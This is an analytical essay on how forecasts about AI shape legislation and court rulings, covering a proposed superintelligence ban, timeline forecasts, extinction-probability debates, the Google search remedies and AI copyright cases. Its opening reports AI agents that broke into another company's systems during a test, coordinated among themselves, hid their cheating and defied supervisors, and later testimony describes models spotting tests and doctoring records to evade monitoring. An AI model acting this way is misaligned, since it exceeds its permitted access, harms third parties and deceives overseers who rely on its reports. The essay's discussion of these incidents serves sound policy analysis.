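By September the sponsors had much better evidence than the quotations in the March bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. It gives the most detail on the attack on Hugging Face, quoting the agents' messages to one another ("We should obey collective") and stating that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the agents hid their cheating and acknowledged to each other that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

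These events have already happened, so believing them doesn't require trusting a forecaster. They show AI pursuing a goal against instructions and concealing it, which supports the second premise of the argument for a rule, that a more capable system would cause harm. They support the first premise less. The agents were looking for answers to an assignment, and Hugging Face stopped them itself. To conclude from this that AI could overthrow governments, one still has to predict that later systems will be far more capable and no easier to control.

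The attack is also a reason to pass much milder laws. A legislator who had seen only this evidence might require companies to isolate their tests properly and report escapes within a day.

Sanders and Casar fill the gap partly with the companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if a system exceeded their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that this condition has been met and that none of the companies has stopped. The argument is clever because it uses the companies' own capability triggers, though a company could answer that an escape during a test falls short of the danger it had described.

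Some employees of AI companies based their support for the bill on forecasts. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His claim is easier to defend than Scholz's, and it still supports a ban for anyone who thinks the good outcome can wait.

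### Two kinds of objection

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, had argued against such bans before this one was proposed. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) wrote that the proposals "rest on speculation, not evidence". He predicted that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken national security, and called current systems "powerful tools, not autonomous threats".

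That description became outdated after about seven months, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July. Castro's own predictions about the effects of a ban were also speculation, although stopping work on the strongest models would probably delay some discoveries. His proposals for incident monitoring and audits have held up better than his description, and the attack is a good argument for both.

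The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, takes the danger as seriously as Sanders does. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. The bill would direct the government to seek an international ban, but American companies would have to stop first. Steinhauser disagrees with the sponsors about the fourth premise, whether this rule would help, and a more accurate timeline would not settle that disagreement.

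### Kokotajlo's testimony

A week after the bill's introduction, Daniel Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. He had worked on forecasts at OpenAI, resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company, and now leads the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028, and he called this a personal guess. His forecast includes a capability, a date and a probability, while none of the ten statements in the moratorium bill has all three.

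He thought the timing mattered because a company with automated research would run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the group of about a thousand that attacked Hugging Face. Humans would be in the position of a board of directors that depends on the staff's own reports. He also expected misbehaviour to become harder to detect, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to doctor the records.

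Kokotajlo did not ask for a ban in his spoken testimony. He first recommended much more transparency, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating research. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. An inspector could check this share much more easily than a "precursor characteristic", although companies would argue about what counts as research.

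### Dates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It has also changed the milestones, so the figures are easy to misread. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A "superhuman coder" is a slightly harder milestone. A "superhuman AI researcher" is harder still, because a company would have to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

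| When | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 2028 | 2030 | Superhuman coder |
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

The dates first moved later by a year or more, then earlier. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays constant, the second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His impression of the model, rather than a measurement, therefore accounts for roughly a third of his 18-month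 shift.

In August the AI Futures Project admitted that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" and added other methods. The simplest starts from how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up at 2 times, expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

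But estimates of the current speed-up varied widely. In a survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 times, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. At 1.04 times, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. The project found it encouraging that three methods gave similar dates, but the same few people had chosen the inputs to all three, and Lifland had seen one set of results before choosing some of his inputs.

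The largest change in the forecasts came on November 10. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Until then Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029, so his testimony was out of date within six weeks.

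METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Applying the same calculation to those bounds gives an effect of AI between about 1.2 and 2.4, so the new dates depend heavily on a number METR is unsure of. The dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That is the right assumption for a legislator asking what will happen without a law, but a reporter who leaves it out turns the forecast into a prediction that no such law will pass.

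Both sides have used the project's dates. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, and he worried about pausing if China did not pause too. When the dates moved later, *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, which gave sceptics an easy argument. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the November dates to defence readers, telling them that superintelligence might come "as soon as next year".

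The day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Reason reported that he then proposed a "skinny bill" on RSI alone for the new Congress. When someone asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once and does not define it.

Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice. Almost none of the predicted dates have arrived, so it is too soon to treat the move to later dates as a refutation or the subsequent move to earlier ones as a vindication. But a median that moves by more than a year in a few months is a poor choice for a statute, because Congress will not revise the statute every few months.

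### Can a probability of extinction justify a law?

Hinton's 10 to 20% concerns the end of humanity, whereas Kokotajlo's 50% concerns a technical milestone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities like Hinton's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they identify three ways of justifying a probability and argue that none of them works for extinction from AI.

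Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rest on personal judgment. There are no similar past cases to count, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, and no theory of AI comparable to the physics that astronomers use, with a record of small impacts, to calculate the risk from asteroids. These judgments differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero.

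A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimates of AI risk can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but telling the two apart with confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters.

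Finally, they argue that a state owes people reasons they could accept for restricting their freedom, and that a guess is not such a reason. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasts of milestones, where forecasters build up a track record, so their argument applies much more to Hinton's number than to Kokotajlo's.

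The best short reply to the essay is a reader's comment under it. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as the essay also says, that restrictions "are likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). And if a policy should help when the risk is negligible, it should also help when the risk is high. A legislature that declines to act is behaving as though p were below the break-even value, even if nobody has stated a value for p.

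Even at the sceptical superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, the expected toll by 2100 would be about 1.3 million Americans, or 17,000 a year, a little under half of current road deaths. That would justify a serious programme of research and inspection, though perhaps not a halt to the whole industry. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the true figure might be one in a million, which would reduce the expected toll to 340 people. The tournament data do not rule out a figure that low.

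The political argument against restricting AI puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restrictions. But the same argument also applies to a company that builds a system that might kill people, because the company imposes that risk on others based on its own contested belief that the system is safe. Sanders makes this point when he says that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of humanity. It is probably the strongest reply, because it requires only a risk that reasonable people take seriously, not a precise probability.

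A second reader raised a problem for both sides. A legislator choosing a policy needs to know how much it would lower the risk, and a single probability of doom does not show that. An astronomer can calculate the danger from an asteroid that nobody tries to deflect, but AI has no such baseline because companies already work on controlling their systems in order to sell them. The reduction in risk from a policy is e in the lead-time test, and neither Hinton's estimate nor the superforecasters' helps a legislator determine it.

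Kokotajlo's call for transparency passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test because outside investigators would be useful after an ordinary hacking incident even if extinction were impossible. The precursor clause fails the test because, if the risk is negligible, Congress would have outlawed the leading AI models needlessly. The case for the clause depends on a probability that nobody has yet found a way to check.

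## The Google search case and the prediction that AI would restore competition

After finding that Google had broken the law in *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta refused one of the strictest orders the government wanted, partly because he hoped AI companies would revive the competition Google had suppressed. Congress can leave a forecast about AI unresolved by not voting on a bill, but a judge who has found that a company broke the law must order a remedy, even if AI is changing the market during the case.

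The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and 38 more states and territories followed two months later. On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. Google had paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make it the default search engine, on terms that in practice shut out its rivals. It paid these distributors more than $26 billion in 2021. Half of all American searches went through the defaults covered by these contracts. Because rivals received fewer searches, they had less data to improve with, which helped Google keep its lead in quality. Google's market share rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020.

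Mehta set out the remedies in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated September 2. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, its Chrome browser and its AI assistants. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and to supply them with search results and advertisements while they built their own systems. But he did not make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying to be the default. The forecast about AI mattered most to his decision to allow those payments.

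### How AI entered the case

"The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote on page 1 of his remedies ruling. No witness at the 2023 trial testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines, although ChatGPT had been public for most of a year. The first witness at the remedies hearing, in April 2025, put that threat at the centre of the case.

Both sides used the prediction. The plaintiffs argued that chatbots might one day challenge Google, so the court should stop Google from shutting them out as it had shut out other search engines. Google argued that competition in AI was already so intense that the court needed to do little, and that further restrictions would handicap the company. Mehta largely accepted the plaintiffs' argument. His order covers chatbots, and companies such as OpenAI can qualify for Google's data.

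Mehta set out the evidence on whether chatbots were replacing search in findings 63 to 66, on pages 43 to 46. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, had testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. In finding 63 Mehta attributed the fall "perhaps" to chatbots, but on page 100 he wrote "likely", without citing new evidence. Safari is only one route to Google, so users could have been reaching it in other ways. After Cue's testimony, Google said publicly that its total searches from Apple devices were still growing.

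The other findings give the prediction less support. A Google executive testified that Gemini, the company's own chatbot, was not diverting a significant number of queries from its search engine. Google's American queries had risen by 1.5 to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. People seldom used chatbots to shop or to reach a particular website, and searches of the second kind make up nearly 12% of Google's total. Still, executives at Google and Apple expected chatbots to take on more shopping queries, which bring in advertising money, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said this would "undoubtedly" happen.

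The Safari figure was the only measurement that supported replacement, and the national figure contradicted it. The other evidence for replacement was executives' expectations. The rise in queries also suggested that AI might strengthen Google rather than weaken it.

Mehta found the AI industry "highly competitive", and many companies had entered it. But OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day. Google's search engine was handling roughly 14 billion, and many of the queries ChatGPT received, such as requests for computer code, would not otherwise have gone to a search engine. The threat to Google therefore came mostly from one company that was still much smaller in search.

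When Google cited AI as a reason to change only its contracts, Mehta asked for evidence that the market had already changed. Microsoft had added AI to its search engine, Bing, and believed it had closed the quality gap on desktop computers, yet no new distributor had made Bing the default. Neeva, a start-up with an AI-based search engine, had left the market because it could not get enough distribution. Mehta concluded on page 110 that AI "has not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics", but on page 128 he gave more weight to the prediction that AI would restore competition.

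### Three predictions about a payment ban

The plaintiffs wanted to stop Google from making almost any search-related payment to distributors. They argued that without Google's money, Apple and the phone makers would look for other partners, and Apple might even build its own search engine. Mehta called the reasons for a ban "sound" but declined to impose one, and his explanation involved three predictions.

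| Prediction | Basis | How Mehta treated it |
|---|---|---|
| A ban could move 31% of queries to Google's rivals | A calculation by Tasneem Chipty, the plaintiffs' economist | "Too speculative", though he said this was not essential to his conclusion (page 120, footnote 11) |
| A ban would harm phone makers, carriers, browser developers and their customers | Testimony from companies that receive such payments, a study, and some agreement between the two sides' economists | Not certain, but likely enough to count decisively against a ban (page 125) |
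| AI companies will be able to compete with Google for distribution | Testimony about competition, and the money flowing into AI | A ground for "hope", and for caution about restricting Google (page 128) |

Chipty had assumed that distributors would switch to another search engine in order to keep earning money. On the witness stand she acknowledged that they might not do so on "day one". This was a real weakness, since Cue testified that Apple would still choose Google because it was best for customers. (Mehta sat without a jury, so he could hear the estimate and then discount it, rather than decide beforehand under Rule 702 whether jurors should hear it.)

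However, a speculative benefit still has some value. If Chipty had a one-in-three chance of being right, and no queries would move otherwise, the expected shift would be about 10%. That is more than the 7% she expected from a sale of Chrome, an estimate that Mehta cited on page 113 without criticism.

Eight companies predicted that the ban would cause harm: Apple, Samsung, Motorola, Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile, Mozilla and Opera. They warned of more expensive phones, less innovation and weaker competition for the iPhone. Mozilla feared that losing the revenue could put its Firefox browser out of business. Mehta wrote that he could not predict "to any degree of certainty" that any of these things would happen, but he found the risk "far from small" and reason enough to refuse the ban.

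### Burdens of proof and corroboration

The burden of proof helped the plaintiffs less than might be expected. Once the government proves an antitrust violation, judges resolve doubts about the remedy against the monopolist, a principle Mehta cited on pages 60 and 66. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment on December 5, explains how he applied it. He first weighed the evidence to decide whether to adopt a remedy at all, and resolved doubts in the plaintiffs' favour only if they remained after that.

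Other precedents required the judge to consider the public and companies that had done nothing wrong. He also quoted the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who wrote that no court should compel a remedy without "a relatively clear appreciation of the likely effects". Supporters of the ban therefore had to show that it would probably do good, while opponents had to show only a serious risk of harm. This approach resembles the precautionary principle, except that the danger came from the court's own order.

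The burden of proof also helps explain why Mehta treated the AI prediction in two ways. Google had been found to have broken the law and was asking for a lighter remedy because of what AI might do, so he resolved the doubt against Google. But a payment ban would also have harmed Samsung and Mozilla, which were not on trial.

Corroboration explains more of the difference between Chipty's 31% and the predicted harm. One economist had produced the 31%, while eight companies predicted harm. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all eight earn money from such payments and would have opposed losing it however small the damage. Chipty's concessions are better evidence because they hurt her own side. She agreed that payments would quite possibly be lower in the first years and did not dispute that consumers might suffer for a time.

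Neither explanation accounts for Mehta's use of an economic study on page 126. The study estimated that if Bing became the default on desktop browsers, Google would lose a lot of market share but consumers would be much worse off. Mehta cited this result as further support for caution. But the study assumed that distributors would switch away from Google, an assumption he had found unrealistic in Chipty's work. If distributors stayed with Google, neither effect would occur.

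He argued that if distributors kept Google as the default without being paid, Google would save tens of billions of dollars and could spend it on improving its products. He therefore had an argument against the ban whether or not distributors switched, and he could have made it without the study. The study also covered only desktop computers, although Google's dominance is greatest on phones.

Of the three predictions, the one about AI had the weakest support for the use Mehta made of it. He hoped that Google would not "simply outbid competitors for distribution if superior products emerge", and pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI. OpenAI, for example, had just raised $40 billion. That would have matched Google's payments to distributors, at their 2021 rate, for about 18 months, with nothing left for training models. Mehta himself had written on page 127 that distributors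 would have reason to stay with Google because it could pay more.

The two passages are consistent only because of the words "if superior products emerge". If a chatbot became so much better than Google that customers would complain about not having it, Apple might accept less money to offer it. Competition could reasonably return this way, but Mehta gave no date or probability for it.

The witnesses also had a stake in the outcome. Of the three the judge quoted on how fierce competition in AI was, two worked for Google and one for OpenAI. Apple had received an estimated $20 billion from Google in 2022, and Cue's testimony that AI companies could challenge Google made a ban on such payments seem less urgent. These accounts still deserve some weight, because the plaintiffs, who had the opposite interest, also presented AI as a possible threat to Google.

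Mehta gave two main reasons for refusing the ban, harm to distributors and harm to consumers. He also wrote that AI made continued payments "more palatable" than they had been after the first trial. If AI does not restore competition, the two main reasons remain, but they may no longer outweigh the case for a ban.

### How the order allows for error

Mehta complained on page 2 that the parties were asking him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which he called not exactly a judge's forte. Several parts of his order limit the damage if his prediction is wrong.

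The plaintiffs had asked for a judgment lasting up to ten years, and Google for one lasting three. Mehta chose six, with one year to set up the remedies and five for them to work. He thought three years was too short because a competitor would need years to catch up, and because European rules introduced five years earlier had not made much difference. He feared that a ten-year order would become outdated, because "technological advancement and product differentiation are what will change market dynamics" (page 221).

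This was another forecast, and it shortened the order by four years. The plaintiffs' proposed order relied less on that forecast. It would have lasted ten years, but could have ended early if Google had complied fully and its rivals together had passed 50% of the market. The order could therefore have lapsed early if AI had transformed search, and would have stayed in place otherwise. But 50% is a very high threshold, so Google might have remained under supervision long after competition became healthy.

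The limit on default contracts works faster. Google wanted multi-year contracts that let partners opt out annually. In December Mehta required every default contract to end within a year, because partners had mostly renewed their old contracts without seriously considering anyone else. If a chatbot overtakes Google in 2028, its maker will wait no more than a year for the next chance to bid, though Google can still win by paying more.

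The order also guards against the possibility that AI does replace search and Google comes to dominate the new market. For instance, Google may not require a phone maker to take Gemini as a condition of getting Google Maps. Google's lawyers had wanted to keep that option, arguing that the company has no market power in chatbots. Mehta replied that Google could not repeat with AI what it had done with search.

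A technical committee helps the plaintiffs enforce these requirements. Its experts advise on which companies should receive Google's data and how those companies must protect it. Mehta had expected the preparations to take about a year. According to a status report of July 30, 2026, published by the US Department of Justice (2026), the two sides were still negotiating over whether anyone could compel the committee's staff to testify. Google has also told Mehta that enforcers are seeking measures beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Delay leaves rivals less time to benefit from the data before the order expires.

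Mehta promised on page 128 to revisit a payment ban, "or a lesser remedy", if his other measures do not substantially restore competition. In a footnote, he mentioned one lesser remedy that would let Google pay for distribution but not for default placement. Nobody had proposed it, and he had too little evidence to judge it.

This reopener covers the right risk, but it has no date and no measure of competition. For example, the plaintiffs could ask for a ban in 2028 because Google still has most of the market, and Google could answer that ChatGPT is thriving. Mehta also did not assign the technical committee to check whether competition has returned. He had rejected a more definite trigger that might have required Google to sell Android, its phone operating system, if competition had not substantially increased after five years. The plaintiffs had offered no evidence that such a sale was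 feasible, and even Chipty thought the idea seemed to go too far.

Courts can be slow to reopen an order. In a 1968 shoe machinery case, the Supreme Court told a trial judge to consider stronger measures because competition had not returned ten years after the judgment. Mehta's order will expire by about the start of 2032.

### The market since the ruling

The financial part of the forecast has held up well. The $100 billion in annualised revenue that Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic is nearly four times what Google paid its distributors in 2021. Both companies spend enormous sums on computing, so they could not put all of that revenue toward a bid for default placement, but such a bid by an AI company is more plausible than it was at the hearing.

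It is less clear that such companies will displace Google. Google's revenue from search advertising was about 15% higher in the quarter of Mehta's ruling than a year earlier. Cue had told the court that companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity had the best chance of challenging Google for the default in Safari, but Apple later chose Google for a different role. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple would base its next AI models, including those behind a new version of Siri, on Google's Gemini.

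None of these figures shows whether rivals have gained a larger share of American searches, which is closer to what the reopener requires a court to decide. They also don't show whether Mehta will get the competition he hoped for, even if he was right about the technology and chatbots take over much of what people now use search engines for. Several companies might compete to provide those chatbots, as he hoped, or Google's might be among the leaders because its search revenue pays for it.

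### The appeals

Google appealed, and the government and the states then filed a cross-appeal on February 3, 2026 (Berg, 2026, *DOJ, AGs Lodge Cross-Appeal Over Google Search Remedies*).

In a brief of May 22, Google asked the appeals court in Washington to throw out the whole finding that it had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its main argument, that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". This argument does not depend on a forecast. A group of academics supported Google in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026).

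The government wants the court to uphold the finding and reconsider the payments. It argues that Mehta made "one legal error" by never determining whether a payment ban was needed, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). This framing is shrewd because appeals judges defer to a trial judge's reading of the evidence but decide questions of law for themselves, so the government does not have to prove that Mehta's hope about AI was unreasonable.

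The description of what Mehta did seems accurate. He found that ending the exclusive terms would not be enough by itself, and he added the data-sharing measures. He did not find that the two together would restore competition without a ban, and he accepted on page 126 that he was giving up a remedy that could help. Google can reply that he did not need to decide whether they would, because the likely harm from a ban was reason enough to refuse it. The dispute is therefore about whether a judge may reject a remedy as too harmful before deciding whether milder ones will work.

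The states object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) agrees, noting that Mehta condemned the payment arrangements in his first ruling and left them in place in his second. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists also asked for a stronger remedy in a brief described in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, compares Mehta's decision with that of Judge Leonie Brinkema, who found that Google had illegally monopolised advertising technology and then declined to break up that business. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets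 Institute, which filed briefs for the government in both cases.

The American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief* makes a prediction by Mehta sound firmer than it was. It says he acknowledged that his refusal to ban payments blunts the data-sharing measures, but he wrote on page 127 that continued payments "could blunt" them. His wording would have supported the brief's argument nearly as well, since a judge who sees that risk might be expected to explain why he accepts it.

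Mehta's caution is easiest to defend on the ground that he can add a payment ban later but could not bring Firefox back if Mozilla closed it. The critics' best answer is that waiting also does lasting damage. At the 2021 rate, Google would pay distributors about $156 billion over the six years of the order, and each year as the default would bring it more queries it could use to improve its search engine. If defaults matter as much for chatbots as they did for search engines, the next few years may determine who leads that market too. Exempting small browser developers from a payment ban would have dealt with the danger to Firefox, but not with the warnings about phone prices.

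The two sides jointly asked the court to prioritize the appeal and hear oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled argument when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on October 21. If Google wins on liability, the order will be overturned and Mehta's hope about AI will no longer matter. If the government wins on the payments, Mehta may have to decide whether a ban on them is necessary, and he could ask for evidence of how AI has affected search since 2025 instead of relying on what executives expected.

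## Copyright cases and the prediction that AI works will flood the market

In the search case, Mehta chose how much weight to give a prediction about AI, but in many copyright cases the statute calls for a prediction. American law lets people copy a protected work without permission if the copying is "fair use", and the Copyright Act lists four factors for deciding whether it is. The first three are the purpose of the use, the nature of the work and the amount copied. The fourth is the effect of the use on the "potential market" for the work or on its value.

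The Supreme Court has called the fourth fair use factor the most important. Judges applying it consider the harm the defendant has done and what would happen if everyone were free to copy in the same way. The purpose is to protect the incentive to create, since people may stop writing books if copying takes away the income.

Authors and publishers suing AI companies predict that models trained on their work will generate so many competing works that human ones go unsold. Lawyers call this market dilution. The prediction combines a forecast of AI capability, that AI will write books people want to read, with a forecast of what readers will buy.

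### The video recorder

The best-known failed prediction in copyright law is that home video recorders would harm film and television studios. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over its Betamax recorder, which people used mostly to record programmes and watch them later. The studios predicted smaller audiences for live broadcasts, repeats and cinemas, though they admitted at trial that they had suffered no harm so far. In 1982 their chief lobbyist, Jack Valenti, told Congress that the recorder was to the film industry what the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home.

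In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. It held that a copyright owner who objects to a non-commercial use must show that "some meaningful likelihood of future harm exists", and found that the studios had not done so. The Court added that judges could presume such harm from a commercial use, but ten years later it limited that presumption to plain duplication. Justice Harry Blackmun warned in dissent that it might be impossible to prove even probable harm while a technology's effects are still speculative. He would have required the owner to show only a potential for harm when the copier adds nothing new.

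By the end of the decade, the studios were earning more from home video than from cinemas, although this money came from selling and renting recorded films, and the case was about taping broadcasts. People often cite the studios' success as a reason to distrust any industry that forecasts its own ruin. The studios were wrong because they assumed their business would stay the same while the technology changed. But record companies made a similar prediction about file-sharing, and American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half between 1999 and 2014, although copying was not the only cause. A judge therefore can't learn much from these outcomes about whether the next such prediction will be right.

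### A forecast the judge believed

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Both sides asked Judge Vince Chhabria for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge may give when the parties don't really dispute the facts. He issued his decision, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California), on June 25, 2025.

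Chhabria opened with his own forecast that generative AI could "flood the market" with songs, articles and books made in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He expected readers to still want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, but wrote that "you can bet" lesser-known biographies of Johnson would suffer. He thought news articles, gardening books and typical romance and spy novels were vulnerable to AI competition, and memoirs less so because people choose them for their authors. AI books would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales, he wrote, but they could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". He concluded that companies would generally have to pay for the books they train on.

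Chhabria then ruled for Meta. The authors had mainly argued two other kinds of harm. One was that Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert had got it to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. The other was the loss of fees for licensing books as training data. Chhabria called that argument circular, because anyone who copies without a licence has by definition not paid for one.

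The authors suing Meta hardly mentioned the prediction that AI works would flood the market. They left it out of their complaint and their own motion, although Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) notes that Judge Chhabria asked about it repeatedly at the hearing. Their only evidence was an expert's short discussion of reports that AI-written books were flooding Amazon. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books shortly afterwards.

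Chhabria wrote that it was "possible, even likely" that Llama would harm the market for books. To conclude that it would, he would have had to infer five things: that people could write competing books with Llama, that they would, that customers would buy these instead of human-written books, that the plaintiffs' books in particular would lose sales, and that training on copyrighted books made Llama meaningfully better at writing the competing ones. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because their claim relied on a similar chain of inferences, but the Supreme Court doubted their prediction, whereas Chhabria believed this one. He admitted that his ruling might be "in significant tension with reality".

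The judge treated the predicted flood as a legislative fact, which needs no proof from the parties, when he described how most such cases should end. But in deciding who won this case, he treated it as a fact about thirteen particular authors. They had to support it with evidence because, he wrote, courts "can't decide cases based on general understandings."

Chhabria faulted the plaintiffs for not showing what Llama could do, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth factor. If the question is what would happen if all companies trained on copyrighted books, it should not matter much whether the books on Amazon came from Llama or from a competitor's model. His complaint that the plaintiffs had not shown which of their own books faced competition was fairer.

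### What the burden of proof did

Fair use is a defence, so Meta had to prove it. Chhabria acknowledged that Meta had not conclusively shown that its copying could do no harm in the future. But when a defendant produces evidence that there has been no harm and the plaintiff produces none in reply, the fourth factor favours the defendant. The plaintiffs didn't need to prove the forecast at this stage. They could have avoided this result with "any evidence that a jury could use" to find in their favour.

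Meta won because the plaintiffs offered nothing against its evidence, although that evidence should have changed few minds. Suppose an author sells 200 copies a month, with ordinary swings of 30 copies either way (all numbers in this example are invented). A 5% loss would be 10 copies, which those swings would hide for a long time. A study covering a few months would therefore probably find no effect whether or not the harm had begun. Suppose it would find no effect 95% of the time if there were no harm and 80% of the time if there were. A judge who started out 70% confident of harm should still be about 66% confident after seeing that result.

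The rule is justified because nobody cross-examines a judge's general impressions, and the studios' predictions in the 1970s must have sounded sensible too. But as Casper and his colleagues pointed out about AI policy, a demand for evidence most delays action on harms too new to have been measured. A mistake of this kind is easier to correct in copyright than in a statute. The suit was not a class action, so Chhabria's ruling affects only thirteen people, and other authors can bring the same forecast to court with better data. The Authors Guild (2025) said Meta had won "only on technical grounds", which is true of the legal theory but understates the importance of the missing evidence.

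Meta also predicted that a ruling against it would stop the development of language models. Chhabria called this "nonsense". A company that loses on fair use can usually carry on by paying for a licence, and he thought companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay. He gave no data for this forecast either, but he pointed out that Meta had been willing to buy licences and had given up because arranging them was too difficult.

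### A forecast that made no difference

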